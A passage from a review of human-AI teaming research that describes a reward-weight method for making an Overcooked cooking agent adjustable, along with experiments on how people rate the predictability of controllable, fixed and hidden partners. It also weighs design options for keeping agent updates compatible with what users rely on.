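Their method, Behavior Shaping, trains a single policy that takes a set of weights as an extra input. Each weight belongs to one kind of behaviour and changes what the agent earns for it:

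agent's reward = shared reward + (the sum, over all behaviours, of weight × number of times the agent does it)

The agent receives a weight for each of three behaviours: putting an onion in the pot, putting soup in a dish and delivering the soup. A weight of 1 encourages the behaviour, −1 discourages it, and 0 is neutral. At the start of each training game, the program draws every weight at random from a bell curve centred on zero. Over 500 million steps, the agent learns what to do under many combinations of weights. After training, anyone can alter the agent's behaviour by changing the weights it receives.

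Suppose a player encourages the agent to add onions but discourages it from dishing up and delivering the soup. If the agent fills the pot and leaves the rest to the player, it earns 3 for the onions and 1 for the shared delivery, or 4 in total. If it also does the other two jobs, it loses 1 for each and earns only 2. It therefore learns to leave those jobs to the player.

The first experiment tested whether this training produces a good partner when nobody adjusts the weights. Fifty-nine people played in five kitchens, with all the weights hidden and set to zero. They made ten comparisons, two in each kitchen, between this partner and one trained by ordinary self-play. For each comparison, they played a 45-second round with each partner, then chose the one they preferred.

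Teams with the new partner delivered significantly more dishes in four of the five kitchens, and most people preferred it in the same four. McDonald and Gonzalez attribute this to the random weights, which gave the agent partners with many different habits during training. In the fifth kitchen, one cook has to do all three jobs, so the weights add no variety to what the other cook does. Unlike in Hanabi, people preferred the partner that helped them score more.

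The second experiment, with 116 people, tested the controls. Everyone played with three versions of the same trained agent:

- The controllable partner had settings that the player chose before each round and could see throughout it.
- The fixed partner had random settings that the player could see but not change.
- The hidden partner also had random settings that never changed, but the player could not see them and learned only that its behaviour was unspecified.

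In each of two kitchens, participants played three rounds with each version, then a last round with the version they chose. After every round they rated their partner on a 21-step scale. The table shows the differences in ratings after adjusting for the number of dishes delivered, the kitchen and the settings.

| Comparison | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed and visible, compared with hidden | +1.76 | +0.39 (not significant) | +0.18 (not significant) |
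| Controllable, compared with hidden | +2.09 | +1.55 | +1.39 |
| Controllable, compared with fixed and visible | +0.01 (not significant) | +0.94 | +0.83 |

People found a partner more predictable when they could see its settings. Choosing the settings themselves added almost nothing to predictability, but it made the partner seem more effective and enjoyable. In the last round, most people chose the controllable partner in every kitchen, according to a model that adjusted for their scores with each partner.

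The comparison in the last row also adjusts for how closely people thought the partner followed its settings. This could hide part of the effect of control if choosing the settings makes people more likely to notice that the partner follows them. The first two rows don't have this problem, and there too the controllable partner scored only 0.33 points higher than the fixed one on predictability.

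People could choose settings that suited them for the controllable partner, while the fixed partner's settings were random, so they had reasons to like the controllable partner besides control itself. The statistical adjustment partly corrects for this. A cleaner test would give one group of players the settings that another group had chosen.

McDonald and Gonzalez also examined which settings people chose for the last round. In three kitchens, players tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, even though different settings scored as well or better. The researchers see this as a preference for predictability, since an agent with one job is easier to anticipate. But they did not ask players for their reasons, and players may instead have wanted to keep a job for themselves.

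### Can control replace a fixed policy?

People rated the hidden partner the least predictable, even though its settings never changed. They rated the controllable partner, which could change its behaviour every round, about two points higher. Over a few short rounds, then, knowing a partner's settings made it seem more predictable than consistent settings did. This is the best evidence against the assumption that people predict an agent mainly from experience of it. However, telling people that the hidden partner's behaviour was unspecified may have made it seem less predictable, and over hundreds of rounds they might have learned how it behaved.

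Giving people control over an agent's settings can therefore provide some of the predictability of a fixed policy, because the person who makes a change knows when it happens and what it is meant to do. This holds only if the agent follows the settings. For each one-point increase in how closely people thought a visible partner followed its settings, they rated it 0.81 points more predictable. When an agent failed to follow its settings, ratings of effectiveness and enjoyment also fell more if people had chosen the settings themselves.

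Settings also give a person little help in predicting what an agent will do in the next few seconds. A player who has encouraged the other cook to handle onions knows roughly what job it will do, but not which way it will walk round the counter. A person can explore the nine combinations of two three-position settings in an afternoon, but an agent that handles someone's correspondence might need dozens of settings. And settings benefit only the person who controls them. Someone who meets a delivery robot in a corridor gains nothing from its owner's settings unless the robot displays them or behaves legibly.

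### Experiments and opinions

McDonald and Gonzalez note that people commonly say in surveys that they want predictable AI teammates, but few studies have tested how predictability affects teamwork. In *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 133 papers with human participants, selected from about 6,000 search results. These included interviews as well as laboratory and field studies, so not all were experiments. They found that many studies neglect adaptability and few examine how teams improve over the long term.

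*Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025) reviews studies in which people and agents adapt to each other. The table-carrying experiment had 69 participants and a study of people and robots moving objects together had 36, but one using a marble maze had only two. In *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that teams need both clearly defined roles and the flexibility to exchange them. Their theoretical framework is intended for future research and doesn't establish how much flexibility people can cope with.

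The experiments in this section all put people to work with an agent, but much of what they recorded was still opinion.

| Experiment | Did the agent change? | What people did | What people said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes with Marvin | Once, halfway through | Money earned | Not part of the main result |
| Hanabi, 2021 and 2025 | No | Game scores | Preference, trust, understanding |
| Carrying a table | Yes, in response to the person | Whether they switched strategy | Trust, satisfaction |
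| Choosing a bottle | Yes, in response to the person | Which bottle they reached | Trust, quality of collaboration |
| Overcooked with controls | Only when the person changed it | Dishes delivered, final choice of partner | Predictability, effectiveness, enjoyment |

The evidence that adaptation can cost a team money comes from behaviour, while the evidence that visible settings make a partner predictable comes from ratings. Ratings can be misleading, and people in the tea-making experiment hardly distinguished predictable from legible motion. Participants in these experiments were never asked what the agent would do next. Marvin's users came closest to making such a prediction, since accepting its advice meant relying on it to be right.

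*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops questionnaire scales for how cooperative a partner seems, using data from 409 people. Of these, 94 played Hanabi with a human, a rule-based agent and a learned agent, but they played only two games with each partner, which leaves little time for a working relationship to develop.

### Four ways to adapt

Designers can limit the damage from an agent's adaptation to people in several ways. One is to let the agent adapt only within fixed limits, for instance by refusing any update whose compatibility falls below a threshold. Marvin's users benefited from compatible updates, and the retraining results suggest that some compatibility can be gained with little loss of performance. But nobody in that experiment went through a long series of updates. If each update preserved 95% of what the previous version got right, and later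 updates never restored what was lost, only about 60% of the original successes would remain after ten updates. Compatibility therefore needs to be measured against what users currently rely on, as well as against the previous version.

Another approach is to hold the agent's behaviour steady and change it only at announced times. *Becoming Team Members* (van Zoelen, van den Bosch and Neerincx, 2021) describes learning together as two alternating stages, one in which partners adapt to the task and each other, and one in which they communicate to sustain what worked. Marvin's users recovered after an incompatible update, which suggests that people can relearn an agent that then stays the same. Taking turns also helps machines learn together. Researchers still need an experiment that gives people the same changes gradually, all at once without warning, and all at once with warning. They also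 need to measure the harm caused by waiting, because an agent that may change only on Mondays will keep repeating a mistake discovered on Tuesday until the following Monday.

Designers can instead show people what has changed. Showing people the agent's settings in Overcooked raised their ratings of its predictability by almost two points, even when they couldn't change the settings. However, the display showed only the current settings, not how the agent differed from before. Bansal and colleagues suggest that explanations could make an imperfectly compatible update acceptable. The doctor would need only one sentence: "The new version is less reliable for patients over 75." But if the 8 new errors in 100 cases had no pattern a person could recognise, she couldn't learn from a short message when to be careful. Researchers could give Marvin's users such a sentence and measure how much of their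 loss it prevents.

The remaining option is to let the person set the agent's behaviour. This has the most direct support, since people rated the controllable partner as more effective and enjoyable and usually chose it when they could. But the evidence comes from short, low-stakes games with two simple settings, and it doesn't show whether people keep their settings up to date over months of work. People can also choose settings badly. Most people whose robot arm followed their preference never reached the better bottle, and many Overcooked players passed over settings that would have scored as well or better.

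A robot that tries to persuade people to follow its strategy before yielding avoids some of that loss, but it gives them less of the control they liked. No experiment here directly compared people whose partner tried to lead them with people whose partner had settings and came with advice on using those settings.
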